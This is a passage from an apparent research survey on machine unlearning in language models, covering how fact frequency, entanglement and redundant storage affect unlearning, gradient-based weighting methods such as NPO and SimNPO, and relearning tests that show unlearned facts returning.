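Mixing facts in a passage did far more harm than rewording the targets. With GA, Llama 2 lost the facts it was meant to retain as fast as it lost the targets, and Gemma 2 lost them slightly faster. Weaker learning does not explain this. According to the preprint, before unlearning, Llama 2 gave the correct completions an average probability of 0.46 after training on passages and 0.47 after training on single sentences in one wording, yet the area under GA was 0.50 for passages and 0.62 for single sentences.

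Removing whole passages worked better in every case. This comparison changes which facts are targeted as well as how they are arranged, since one set is ten complete biographies and the other is a hundred scattered facts. The one-fact-per-sentence version, which keeps the targets the same, recovered most of the loss in Llama 2, more than half in Gemma 2, and less in Qwen3. Some of that recovery may come from a closer match in form, because the unlearning texts were also single sentences about single facts.

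The authors' results for the mixed passages were more uneven when a passage was one long answer that combined all 20 facts. GA still reached 0.58 on Llama 2, but task vectors reached only 0.50 or 0.51, and both methods stayed below 0.5 on Qwen3.

Mixing may matter so much because a single phrase can teach the model several facts. One of the paragraphs describes Richard Perry as the father of "Reid, Reed, Raymond, and Quentin Perry", which teaches four. An update that makes the model less likely to name Richard as Reid's father could easily disturb what it has learned about the other three. Wu and colleagues suggest that such shared wording causes the facts to be strengthened or weakened together during training. They also cite Allen-Zhu and Li, who found that after training on paraphrased biographies, a model's internal representation of a person's name could encode all the facts about that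 person. Wu and colleagues did not examine internal representations in their own experiment, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

### Do frequent facts have both problems?

A frequent fact is likely to be entangled with other facts as well as stated in many wordings. Writers usually mention that Paris is the capital of France while discussing something else, such as the city's population, a treaty signed there or the train from London. If both of Wu and colleagues' results hold in pretraining, unlearning a frequent fact means suppressing more wordings and could damage more of the facts entangled with it.

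Entanglement may nevertheless work differently for famous facts. All three versions of a paragraph about Richard Perry contained the same facts, so a target never appeared without its neighbours. Paris is mentioned as the capital alongside different facts in each document, and many of these mentions appear almost alone, in quizzes or lists of countries. That variety might help a model separate the fact from any one neighbour. An obscure birthplace that occurs on only one web page always appears with the same facts, so in this respect rare facts resemble targets in mixed passages more than famous facts do. Wu and colleagues varied wording and passage structure but not the mixture of facts around a target, so their results do not show whether entanglement affects frequent facts or rare ones more.

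### When a document to be removed contains a fact to be kept

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *DUSK* ("Do Not Unlearn Shared Knowledge") to test how well methods unlearn a set of documents when other documents contain some of the same facts. The documents present facts in different styles. Some facts appear in every set, and others appear in only one. A good method should remove the targeted set's wording and unique facts but keep the shared facts. Most of the nine methods they tested could remove the wording, but the methods often failed to remove the unique facts without damaging the shared ones.

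*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, by Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, reports a similar failure on real articles. When they used GA and NPO to remove single Wikipedia articles from a model with 1 billion weights, the model lost knowledge from closely related articles about as fast as it lost facts specific to the target article.

They propose to solve this before training begins. A group of shared neurons is active for every article, and each article also activates its own random selection of 100 neurons from a pool of 8,000. When an article states a fact, training updates both groups. But every other article also changes the shared neurons, while relatively few change any one article's selection, so a fact found in only one article is stored in that selection first. Once the model predicts the fact well, further training does little to store it in the shared neurons. If many articles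 repeat a fact, they keep reinforcing it in the shared neurons.

Developers can then remove an article by never switching on its selection of neurons. When Ghosal and colleagues did this, the model lost most facts specific to the article but kept shared facts almost unchanged, much like a model retrained without the article. This shows how the number of sources can affect where a fact is stored, but the architecture was designed to produce that separation. An ordinary model has no reserved neurons in which single-source facts could collect.

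### Questions that take another route

If a model can recall a fact in several ways, unlearning it with one form of question should leave the model able to answer other forms. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, using real facts the model had learned in pretraining, without fine-tuning it on them first. For the Challenger disaster, they listed 25 facts and asked about each directly, in reverse and indirectly. For example, they asked directly how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart, and in reverse which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. In the indirect form, they asked about "the disaster of January 1986" without naming the shuttle.

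They first unlearned the topic from a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion weights, using an earlier set of training questions. After NPO, direct questions and their paraphrases recovered 4 of the 25 facts, but reversed questions recovered 23. After RMU, direct questions and their paraphrases recovered 1 fact, and reversed questions recovered all 25. GD left only 4 facts recoverable by any question, but it cut the average score on retained questions from 51% to 24%.

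The reversed questions may exaggerate how much survived. A model that knows only that Challenger broke apart soon after launch could name the right shuttle without remembering the 73 seconds. But RMU also failed on the indirect questions, which require the fact itself. Direct and indirect questions together recovered 20 of the 25 facts.

Peleg and colleagues then repeated the unlearning with their own data, which includes direct and reversed questions in many phrasings. NPO now left 3 facts recoverable by at least one question, down from 24. Another method, PDU, went from 23 to 9, while RMU still left all 25. Most of this improvement was on reversed questions, which the models had now trained on. The training data contained no indirect questions, and the gains on those were smaller. The number of facts that either a direct or an indirect question could recover fell from 7 to 3 with NPO, and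 only from 6 to 5 with PDU. The new data also included a better selection of facts to keep, so the variety of the questions may not explain all of the improvement.

Wu and colleagues' experiment provides similar evidence. When only the target facts had been learned in three wordings, unlearning with three new descriptions was always at least as effective as unlearning with one. But using three descriptions usually helped just as much with facts learned in a single wording, so the experiment does not show that facts learned in several wordings have a particular need for more varied unlearning data.

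### Redundant storage inside models

If a model can still answer reversed or indirect questions about a fact after unlearning, that suggests it stored the fact in several places. But the model could behave the same way if it stored the fact once and the unlearning method blocked only one way of reaching it. Researchers have to intervene inside the model to tell which explanation is right.

*Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) reported that distinct sets of neurons, which are single units in the model's fully connected layers, can store the same fact. The model can produce the fact only if at least one of these sets is active. Each set may also help store other facts, so the sets are not merely spare copies. The paper called them "degenerate" knowledge neurons, using a biology term for different structures that can do the same job.

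Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, extended the search to groups of any size in GPT-2 and Llama 2. They located the neurons involved in a fact and grouped those that were strongly connected. They kept only groups that could produce the answer when active on their own. Then they switched off every combination of groups and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell.

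In GPT-2, switching off some but not all of a fact's groups reduced this probability by an average of 9%, while switching off all of them reduced it by 56%. For facts with four groups, the reductions were 12% and 92%. The probability fell only slightly as long as at least one group was left, then dropped sharply when none were. Occasionally it rose after Chen and colleagues switched off part of the network.

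This is direct evidence that a model can store a fact redundantly, and it suggests how unlearning could fail. A method might disable one group of neurons but barely change the answers, or it might change the answers to one kind of question but leave intact another group that can still express the fact. The evidence does not show how common such redundancy is, because Chen and colleagues selected groups that could each express the fact on their own. They also switched neurons off by hand, whereas GA and similar methods adjust many weights at once and could weaken several groups together.

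Neither study compared frequent facts with rare ones, or facts learned in one wording with facts learned in many. Evidence from inside models therefore supports redundant storage, but that extra exposures or wordings cause it is still an inference. Researchers could test this inference by counting such groups for facts with known exposure counts, such as the capitals in Dolma, or by training small models on ten identical biographies of some people and ten reworded biographies of others.

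## Why equal unlearning pressure works unequally, and methods that adjust it

Frequent facts may resist unlearning because the model stores them redundantly, but a simpler reason would apply even to a fact stored in a single place. Most unlearning methods build on gradient ascent, which makes smaller updates when the model gives the answer a higher probability. A well-learned fact therefore gets the smallest updates at the start, although its probability has to drop the most.

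### One fact with two possible answers

Suppose a model can answer a question in only two ways, "Paris" or "Lyon". Let p be the probability of the right answer and m its log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). At even odds m is 0, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1. The slope of log p with respect to m is

d(log p)/dm = 1 − p

GA lowers log p by moving m down this slope. In continuous time, with the step size set to 1,

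dm/dt = −(1 − p) = −1/(1 + e^m)

Rearranging this gives dt = −(1 + e^m) dm. Adding up the time from a starting value m₀ down to 0 gives

time to even odds = m₀ + e^(m₀) − 1

| Starting probability | Log-odds m₀ | First push (1 − p) | Time to even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.01 | 103 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.001 | 1,005 |

All four facts would pass an ordinary test, yet the last takes about a thousand times as long to unlearn as the first.

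The fall is also very uneven. A fact that starts at 0.99 takes 92 of its 103 units to fall to 0.9, then 10 more to reach 0.5 and only 3 more to reach 0.1. This resembles the sudden drop in popular facts when Borisiuk and colleagues weakened the retain loss in UNLamb.

The same equation relates this delay to exposure. Ordinary training raises m at the same rate, 1 − p, at which GA lowers it, so a fact that needed 103 units of training to rise from a probability of 0.5 to 0.99 needs 103 units of GA to return to 0.5. If each encounter in training supplies one unit, a fact seen ten times as often needs ten times as much GA.

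Gradient difference could widen the gap further. Suppose that training on the retain set, which rewards confident, correct answers to similar questions, indirectly pushes m up at a small constant rate r. Then m falls only if 1 − p is greater than r. With r = 0.05, m falls for a fact with p = 0.9 but rises for one with p = 0.99. This might explain why GD hardly changed those popular facts when λ was high, though nobody has measured such a push directly.

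### Where the simple model fails

The two-answer model predicts that a surer fact takes longer to unlearn, but it cannot explain why a surer fact would overtake a less sure one. The speed of unlearning depends only on m, so both facts follow the same path, with the surer one always behind. Yet popular facts did overtake rare ones in the fine-tuned Llama models that Borisiuk and colleagues tested. Krishnan and colleagues' biography experiment also didn't show the tenfold delay, as answers about frequent and rare people disappeared along similar curves.

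Shared weights are the most likely reason. In a real network, an update aimed at one fact also changes others, which the model above leaves out by giving each fact its own independent m. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) scored how strongly each fact was connected to other facts in a model. Before unlearning, models recalled well-connected facts more often, with average correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After GA combined with a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions, the correlation between connectedness and recall turned negative in all eight pairings of model and subject area, at −0.14 to −0.25. The paper attributes this to well-connected facts depending on weights that many other forget-set facts also use, so ascent on each of those facts damages them again.

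These correlations are modest, but they show how a popular fact could start out stronger in the model and still weaken more during unlearning. The effect also depends on the method. The correlation was only 0.16 to 0.33 after an older technique that fine-tunes the model on generic substitutes for the unwanted text.

The optimiser also affects how long each fact takes to unlearn. Most developers train language models with Adam or a variant of it, which divides each weight's update by a running average of the recent gradient size. If the forget set held a single fact, this division would cancel the factor 1 − p, and m would fall at a steady rate. A fact at 0.99 would then take about twice as long as one at 0.9 (4.6 units against 2.2) instead of ten times as long. In a mixed forget set, facts with lower p produce larger gradients and dominate the average, so those with the highest p would still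 tend to change slowly.

Finally, a real fact has a different m for each wording of a question about it, and unlearning on one wording changes that wording's m the most. The time to reach even odds on one wording therefore doesn't limit how long the fact can survive in others.

### What NPO and SimNPO change

NPO and SimNPO both multiply the GA update by a weight that depends on how probable the unwanted answer is. Let P be the current probability of the whole answer, P₀ its probability before unlearning and n its length in tokens. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant that sets how quickly the weight responds. Fan and colleagues write the NPO loss for one example as

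NPO loss = −(2/β) × log σ(−β × log(P/P₀))

Its gradient is the GA gradient multiplied by

NPO weight = 2P^β / (P^β + P₀^β)

At the first step P equals P₀, so the weight is 1 for every fact and NPO begins as GA. The weight then shrinks as P falls. Unlike GA's loss, NPO's cannot go below zero.

With its optional margin term set to zero, SimNPO's loss and weight are

SimNPO loss = −(2/β) × log σ(−(β/n) × log P)

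SimNPO weight = (1/n) × 2P^(β/n) / (1 + P^(β/n))

SimNPO's weight is largest for answers to which the model currently assigns high probability, from the first step onwards. Fan and colleagues designed it to correct what they call reference model bias. NPO measures progress relative to each answer's starting probability, so it keeps lowering the probability of answers that were already unlikely. Suppose one single-token answer's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.099 and another's falls from 0.2 to 0.02. With β = 1, NPO gives both a weight of 0.18, although the first is still five times as probable. SimNPO gives them weights of 0.18 and 0.04.

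Fan and colleagues compared NPO and SimNPO on TOFU and found that NPO left strongly memorised answers further from the retrained model. They also expected NPO to put too much unlearning pressure on long answers, which the original model tends to predict less well and which may therefore be easier to unlearn.

But neither weight removes the factor 1 − p, because both multiply a gradient that already contains it. The table shows the first push on m for a one-token answer, with β = 1.

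| Starting probability | GA | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.095 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

SimNPO narrows the gap between the top and bottom rows from eightyfold to about 27-fold, but entirely by pushing less on the answer the model was unsure of. The answer at 0.99 moves no faster than under GA. To cancel the factor of 1 − p, a method would need a weight of 1/(1 − p), which is 100 at p = 0.99, while SimNPO's weight never exceeds 1. SimNPO still helps indirectly, because the easy answers no longer fall unchecked. Developers can therefore unlearn for longer or with larger updates before the model breaks down, which gives the hard answers time to fall.

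### Why ascent is unstable when the two sets overlap

Longer unlearning is risky if the forget and retain sets have much in common. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, argue that ascent often fails for exactly this reason. They first consider a forget set chosen at random from the training data. A model retrained without those examples should do about as well on them as on any other unseen data. More precisely, if the forget set has N examples, the chance that the retrained model's accuracy on them differs from its general accuracy by at least ε is no more than

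2 × e^(−2Nε²)

For 1,000 random examples and a difference of five percentage points, that is about 1.3%. An accurate model should therefore remain accurate on the forget set. A method that keeps lowering accuracy on the forget set soon pushes it below the retrained model's, and because the forget set resembles the rest of the data, accuracy on the rest falls too.

Their second case is logistic regression, a simple classifier with one coefficient for each feature. Under the simplifying assumptions of Mavrothalassitis and colleagues, they can solve for each coefficient w exactly. For a feature that always points towards the correct answer, and with a penalty c on large coefficients, their solutions amount to:

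- Original model: w × e^w = (share of all examples with the feature) / c
- Retrained model: w × e^w = (share of retained examples with it) / c
- Descent on the retain set plus ascent on the forget set: w × e^w = (share of retained examples with it − share of forget examples with it) / c

Suppose the feature occurs in 95 of 900 examples to retain and 5 of 100 examples to forget, and c is 0.1. The original coefficient is 0.567. Retraining would raise it slightly, to 0.587, because the feature is more common in the retained data. Ascent moves it towards 0.380 instead, because it pushes against the feature wherever it appears in the forget set. Every step towards the ascent solution takes this coefficient further from its retrained value, so stopping early cannot help. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove that this happens for forget sets of certain sizes, and in those cases leaving the model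 unchanged is the better choice.

They also tested image classifiers, comparing 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones. Most runs of GA, with or without descent on the retain set, either hardly changed the model or broke it. When they removed ten random images, some runs seemed to succeed, but only with the right learning rate and stopping point, which can't be identified without the retrained models. No run showed any sign of unlearning the images that most influenced the model. For another chosen set, a few runs worked, but they took about a quarter as much computation as retraining to remove 0.2% of the data.

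Nobody has repeated this analysis for facts with known exposure counts in a language model. It would probably apply most strongly to famous facts, because texts that mention Paris as the capital share so many features with texts the developer wants to keep. But the analysis uses the retrained model as its standard. A developer who wants the model to stop saying "Paris" altogether is deliberately going further than that standard requires, so the theory describes the drawbacks of that goal more than a failure to reach it. The criticism also does not apply to methods that do not try to worsen performance on the forget set.

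### Stopping each passage separately

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues point out that different examples unlearn at different speeds, so a good stopping point would have to be set separately for each one. Bărbulescu and Triantafillou had already built on this idea with a selective version of gradient ascent, which remeasures the memorisation of each passage as unlearning proceeds and applies ascent only to passages above a threshold. They also proposed a method based on task vectors.

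Selective ascent stops pushing a passage down once its score falls below a threshold, which avoids the waste that Fan and colleagues criticise in NPO. It cannot make the remaining passages fall faster. A common threshold is also crude, because a model that had never seen a passage of standard legal wording would still predict much of it, but would predict almost none of a stranger's phone number. Pushing both down to the same score suppresses the legal passage too much or leaves the phone number partly memorised.

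Baluta and colleagues saw gradient ascent overshoot less when a sentence's trace started higher. It did not push the traces of hard, often repeated sentences below the level expected of unseen text.

### What a difficulty score measures

A method that adjusts to difficulty needs a way to measure it, and the most common choice, memorisation, has two meanings that give opposite answers for famous facts. Bărbulescu and Triantafillou measured how much of a passage the model can predict. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses a definition by Feldman and Zhang that compares two sets of trained models:

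memorisation = chance of a correct prediction when the example is in the training data − chance when it is left out

A web page that says Paris is the capital of France scores about zero on the second measure, while the only page that gives a private person's birthplace could score close to 1. The sentence about Paris may well count as more strongly memorised under the first measure.

Unusual examples, which models learn late in training, tend to score high on Feldman and Zhang's measure of memorisation. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) sorted the training examples of image classifiers by this measure and found that highly memorised forget sets were generally harder to unlearn. This follows almost directly from the definition, because the original and retrained models' outputs differ most on these examples, so an unlearning method has more to change. Methods that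 train the model on wrong labels showed the reverse pattern, and different methods worked best at low, medium and high memorisation. The paper therefore suggests choosing a different algorithm for each kind of example, a bigger adjustment than changing a weight.

A developer who used this second measure to allocate unlearning pressure would apply most of it to the lone birthplace and almost none to Paris. This allocation suits untraining but not the removal of a famous fact.

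Cheng and Agarwal base their score on the model's internal pathways instead. They first run an unlearning procedure to find two groups of examples, one whose loss rises sharply and one whose loss stays low. They repeat this five times with different random seeds and keep the examples that appear every time. For each group, they trace the connections that contribute most to the original model's predictions, which together form a circuit. They do the same for any new example and compare its circuit with the two reference circuits:

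difficulty = (1 − similarity to easy circuit) / [(1 − similarity to easy circuit) + (1 − similarity to hard circuit)]

The difficulty score runs from 0 (easy) to 1 (hard). It was tested by using it to pick easy and hard forget sets from TOFU and unlearning each set with the same settings. Effectiveness here is 100 minus the ROUGE score on the forget set, in percentage points.

| Method | Default set | Hard set | Easy set | Gap between easy and hard |
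|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD | 43.4 | 33.2 | 50.4 | 17.2 |
| NPO | 54.0 | 35.7 | 57.9 | 22.2 |
| SimNPO | 65.5 | 47.9 | 67.3 | 19.4 |
| UNDIAL | 68.3 | 57.9 | 68.6 | 10.7 |
| Average | 57.8 | 43.7 | 61.1 | 17.4 |

On average, the hard sets were 14.1 points worse than the default set and the easy sets 3.3 points better. Removing the hard sets reduced the score on retained facts by 2.4 points, so they were also harder to remove without collateral damage.

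TOFU's fine-tuning gives each question and answer the same number of passes, yet there was a 17-point gap between facts with practically equal exposure. A good deal of the variation in difficulty therefore has causes other than exposure, such as how an answer overlaps with others or how predictable its wording is.

The table also provides a rough check on the adaptive losses. If NPO and SimNPO corrected for difficulty well, the gap between easy and hard facts should be smaller than under GD, but it was larger for both. UNDIAL had the smallest gap. This fits the arithmetic above, because UNDIAL trains the model towards a lower target probability q, so the push on m is p − q, which does not vanish as p approaches 1. But one comparison with one group of settings per method is weak evidence, and in DUET, UNDIAL removed far more of the rare facts than of the popular ones from the fine-tuned Llama.

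The circuit score predicts difficulty before the main unlearning run, but Cheng and Agarwal need several earlier runs to build the reference circuits. They use the score to select forget sets and have not yet turned it into a method that applies more pressure to hard facts.

### Giving some tokens more weight

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning*, compare two general ways to distribute unlearning pressure across tokens. Saturation weighting gives more to tokens that the model has not yet unlearned, and importance weighting gives more to tokens that carry the meaning. To test importance weighting, they labelled the important tokens in TOFU's answers by hand, including the names of the universities in an answer about where a geologist studied.

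The important tokens tended to be those the model gave low probabilities, which is a problem for any method that pushes harder on likely tokens. In "completed her Bachelor's at the University of Karachi", the fact to remove is "University of Karachi", and the words before it are easy to predict from grammar and common phrasing. A saturation weight can therefore be largest on words that don't need to be unlearned.

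Yang and colleagues then replaced the hand labels with two formulas, a saturation weight of p^β and an importance weight of (1 − p)^β. When β is 1, multiplying each weight by the factor 1 − p gives pushes of p(1 − p) and (1 − p)². A token with probability 0.2 gets 16 times the push of a token with probability 0.99 under saturation weighting, and 6,400 times under importance weighting. Importance weighting may find the words that matter within an answer, but it would leave a very well-learned fact almost untouched if the model is sure of those words too.

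Both kinds of weighting did better than plain GA in tests on the smallest TOFU forget set. It is less clear how they compare with each other, because Yang and colleagues credit saturation weighting with better retention and importance weighting with more complete unlearning, but their table shows the reverse. The table reports extraction strength, which is higher when the model needs less of an answer in its prompt to supply the rest. For Llama-2, importance weighting scored 0.408 on retained answers and 0.092 on the targets, while saturation weighting scored 0.386 and 0.057. Multiplying the two weights gave 0.428 and 0.065, the best retention of the three. They also found that very uneven weights left too much of the targeted knowledge in the model, while nearly uniform ones damaged the retained facts.

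*Learning What to Forget* (2026) replaces such formulas with learned token weights. On TOFU's 5% forget set, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, these weights reduced extraction strength on the targets from 0.727 to 0.041, compared with 0.100 for NPO and 0.178 for GD. They also preserved more of the other answers, scoring 0.696 compared with 0.644 for NPO and 0.620 for GD. However, the facts again had equal exposure.

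Changing the loss is another way to avoid the vanishing push. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025) flattens the differences between the scores that the model computes for each token before converting them to probabilities. In the two-answer case, a penalty of m²/2, where m is the difference between the two scores, would have a similar effect. Its push is m, so a fact at probability 0.99 gets a push of 4.6 and one at 0.9 gets 2.2. The push is strongest for the facts the model is most sure of and fades as the model approaches even odds, which gives the method a natural stopping point.

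The same method adjusts the balance between forgetting and retention while it runs. Instead of fixing λ in advance, the developer sets a limit on the retain loss, and a controller updates λ. In its standard form the rule is

new λ = old λ + step size × (retain loss − limit), but never below zero

If the retain loss exceeds the limit, λ grows and protects the other knowledge. If the loss is below the limit, λ shrinks and forgetting speeds up. Such a controller should reduce the need to search for a good λ, on which the UNLamb results depended heavily. It still applies a single λ to all facts, so it protects the retain set but treats Paris the same as an obscure birthplace.

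*FaLW* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses unlearning when the forget set is very uneven. Researchers mostly test unlearning on balanced sets, but real requests, such as a user's activity records, often contain a few common kinds of item and a long tail of rare ones. The method reweights the loss according to how far each item has been forgotten. A forget set that mixes a few famous facts with many obscure ones would pose a similar problem.

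### Popularity as a guide to pressure

The methods so far examine the model to decide where to apply unlearning pressure. AdaPop, a method from *The More Popular, The Harder to Forget* (2026), instead adjusts unlearning to the popularity of the fact. This is attractive because a developer can look up popularity without running the model, and because popularity might indicate redundant storage that a single question would miss.

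In the two-answer model, if unlearning time grows in proportion to exposure, the weight should too. By the counts in Dolma, the capital of France would need about 415 times the weight of Aruba's. That would be manageable at first, because the push is tiny while the model is very sure of the answer. But the push grows with 1 − p, and by p = 0.5 the French capital would be getting 415 times the push that Aruba's would get at the same probability. A fixed weight large enough to start lowering p would therefore be far too large to use safely later. Any popularity weight on GA would have to shrink as the answer became less likely, or be paired with a controller that protects the retain set.

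If a popularity score wrongly rates a familiar fact as rare, as an exact search of Dolma did with *Othello*, the unlearning method applies too little pressure and the model retains the fact. If the score rates a poorly known fact as popular, the method applies more pressure than needed, and the excess damages neighbouring knowledge. Scores based on page views are prone to this second error because they are the same for every fact about an entity.

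Developers who cannot search the training data can compare several proxies for how often a fact appeared in it. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) scores a fact's popularity by how many other facts in a knowledge graph point to its answer. It checks this score against how often the name appears in 200,000 Wikipedia articles and a year of page views. When such measures disagree about a fact, a strong popularity weight is hard to justify.

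Even a perfect exposure count could lead to the wrong adjustment. In DUET's fine-tuned Llama, GA already removed more of the popular facts, so extra pressure on them would have widened the gap. The same adjustment would have helped in the pretrained model, where the popular facts survived better. The right weight depends on how the model learned the facts and which method is removing them. The probability the model gives to an answer takes little compute to measure and responds to both. Popularity seems more useful for flagging facts that need testing in many wordings than for directly setting how much pressure to apply.

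### Removal, or more even suppression?

Adjusting the pressure can make the scores of frequent and rare facts more similar after unlearning. It is doubtful that this also removes the information, mainly because nearly all of these methods measure progress by the probability of particular words after a particular prompt. Once that probability is low, the method reduces the fact's weight and stops training against it, even if the model could still produce the fact from a different prompt.

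Krishnan and colleagues' biography experiment comes closest to a direct test because it included SimNPO. In biography completion, SimNPO left the same hidden gap between frequent and rare facts as GD did. SimNPO's weight could not adjust for that gap because the answers used to compute the weight had already become unlikely.

The learned weights in *Learning What to Forget* show a similar discrepancy. They reduced extraction strength by 94%, but the score for surviving knowledge on reworded questions, as judged by another language model, fell by only 59%, from 90.5 to 37.5. That is still lower than NPO's 47.5, so the improvement carries over to new wordings, but much less completely than the extraction result suggests. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) reports the same kind of gap between standard tests and changed questions.

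In *ShadowBench*, knowledge of both popular and niche entities survived unlearning with NPO plus a penalty for drifting from the original model. When a question described a popular entity indirectly, the model wrote out the forbidden name in its reasoning in more than 74% of cases and used it to reach the answer. It never wrote out the names of niche entities, so a test that looked only for leaked names would have counted them as fully forgotten. But the model still answered 60% to 90% of the indirect questions about them correctly, apparently by linking one attribute to another.

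Stronger pressure on answers the model is confident in does not solve this by itself. PDU, a primal-dual method with an adjustable retain weight, left most of Peleg and colleagues' Challenger facts recoverable until they used more varied training questions and a better choice of facts to keep. A method could combine stronger pressure with varied questions by testing each fact in several wordings during unlearning and setting its weight from the highest probability among them. The fact would then keep receiving pressure until its probability was low in every tested wording. Even then, the model might relearn the fact quickly, which only a relearning test can detect.

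## How readily unlearned facts return

The simplest relearning test is to train the unlearned model on the forget set, which teaches it the facts again. A stricter version is to train the model on some of the forgotten facts and test it on others.

### Training on some facts and testing others

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) test unlearning on facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the year the World Health Organization was founded and the years of unrelated events. They apply unlearning to all the facts, split them at random, retrain the model on one part and test it on the rest. If the retrained model answers correctly on the rest far more often than guessing would allow, the information must still have been in its weights. In that case, unlearning had hidden the facts as a group, and retraining on some of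 them made the others accessible again.

Retraining can also raise scores for reasons unrelated to stored knowledge. For example, the model may get used to the question format or learn which answers are common. Researchers therefore need to give the same retraining to a control model that never learned the facts.

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 held-out questions correctly before unlearning, 30 after it, and 70 after retraining on other facts. Then

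share of lost accuracy recovered = (70 − 30) / (80 − 30) = 80%

If the control reaches 35 after the same retraining, a model with no stored knowledge of the facts can be expected to score 35. Measured from that baseline, the recovered share is (70 − 35) / (80 − 35), or 78%. The control makes little difference here, but it would matter a great deal if the unlearned model had only risen from 30 to 35. That would look like a 10% recovery, even though a model without the stored facts also reached 35.

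Deeb and Roger instead report a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. If the original model stays at 80, the recovery rate in this example is 70/80, or 88%. Even a model that only guesses would have a recovery rate of 31%, because it would score 25 on questions with four options.

### Facts from pretraining and facts from fine-tuning

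Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama 3 8B. Three of their four datasets contained knowledge from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, exam questions from MMLU, and a hazardous-knowledge benchmark with overlapping questions removed. The fourth contained random birth years for invented people, which they taught the model by fine-tuning. They made the model unlearn the facts as plain text, then retrained it on 628 multiple-choice questions and tested it on another 157. Their main results include only runs that lowered accuracy on retained knowledge by 5% or less.

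For the pretrained facts, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods (GD, RMU and training on wrong answers). For the invented birthdays, it was high with RMU but below 35% with the other two methods. Accuracy with those two methods was therefore also below 35%, since the original model cannot score more than 100%. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached 31.2% after the same retraining, so there was little sign that GD or training on wrong answers had left the birthdays in the weights.

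A further experiment showed that the test can detect hidden birthdays. Deeb and Roger taught the birthdays to the first half of the model's layers and then unlearned them by changing only the second half, so the knowledge had to remain in the model. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays was 35% after unlearning, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83%. The test could still miss facts that a method had each hidden in a different part of the model, because retraining on one fact might then not restore the others.

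Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse. Exposure may also matter, since the year of a major event probably appears in many pretraining documents, whereas the birthdays appeared only in a short fine-tuning run. But the two kinds of fact also differ in subject, wording and stage of training, so the comparison can't show which difference was responsible. It does suggest that benchmarks such as TOFU, which add their facts by fine-tuning, can make unlearning look more durable than it would be for pretrained knowledge.

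Stronger unlearning did not prevent the return of pretrained facts. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on knowledge the model was meant to keep fell to 25%, retraining restored much of its knowledge of the years.

### Same topic or same form?

Retraining on text from outside the forget set can also bring unlearned facts back. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied what they call benign relearning, in which the retraining text is harmless and does not contain the answers. In one experiment, they made Llama 2 memorise an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel and used GA or NPO to remove it. After they trained the model on general facts about the main characters, it reproduced much more of the excerpt than it had after unlearning.

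They also used GA to make a small model, Phi-1.5, unlearn ten TOFU authors, then retrained it on questions that never mentioned one book by each author. After light unlearning, the omitted titles returned in more than 70% of cases, but they returned less often after longer unlearning. More retraining did not always bring back more titles, because the success rate fell after about 40 steps.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that a retraining text's relevance to the unlearned facts affects their recovery much less than an earlier benchmark, BLUR, had suggested. BLUR sorted retraining texts into three levels of relevance and found that the most relevant texts restored the most. However, the texts differed in length, so one pass through them gave the model different numbers of updates, and BLUR measured recovery only at the end of the pass, although it often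 peaked earlier. When Yoon and colleagues gave every text the same number of updates and took the best score along the way, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. "Lorem ipsum" filler restored Harry Potter trivia about as well as descriptions of Harry Potter did.

They then compared topic with form directly, using TOFU questions that give an author's birthplace and date of birth and ask for the full name. One retraining set asked other things about the same authors. The other asked for the names of different authors, in almost the same words as the target questions. To measure how alike two texts are, Yoon and colleagues count the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other:

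similarity = 1 − (number of edits / length of the longer text)

Similarity to the target questions averaged 0.45 for the same-form set and 0.23 for the same-topic set. After 50 steps of GA, training on the same-form questions restored the names within a few updates, while training on the same-topic questions restored none of them. This is surprising because the same-topic questions contain the missing names. One asks where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, yet training on it did not help the model name the author born in Kuwait City.

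The forgotten names seem to return because unlearning acted more on the stock phrasing than on the names. Yoon and colleagues measured the loss separately for stock words such as "The full name of the author is" and for the name that follows. The loss on the stock words rose faster during unlearning. The model had partly stopped producing this kind of sentence, and training it on such sentences with any author's name restored both the sentence and the forgotten name.

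"Syntax" may be too narrow a term for this, because the same-form questions also ask for the same kind of information in the same direction. A smaller experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests that form and content work together. They trained Llama 2 on lists of first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" recurred, unlearned the lists, and retrained the model on various texts without "Mark". English text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair in 100% of tests. Japanese text with the same ending restored it in only 9%, no better than gibberish, and English women's names in 20%.

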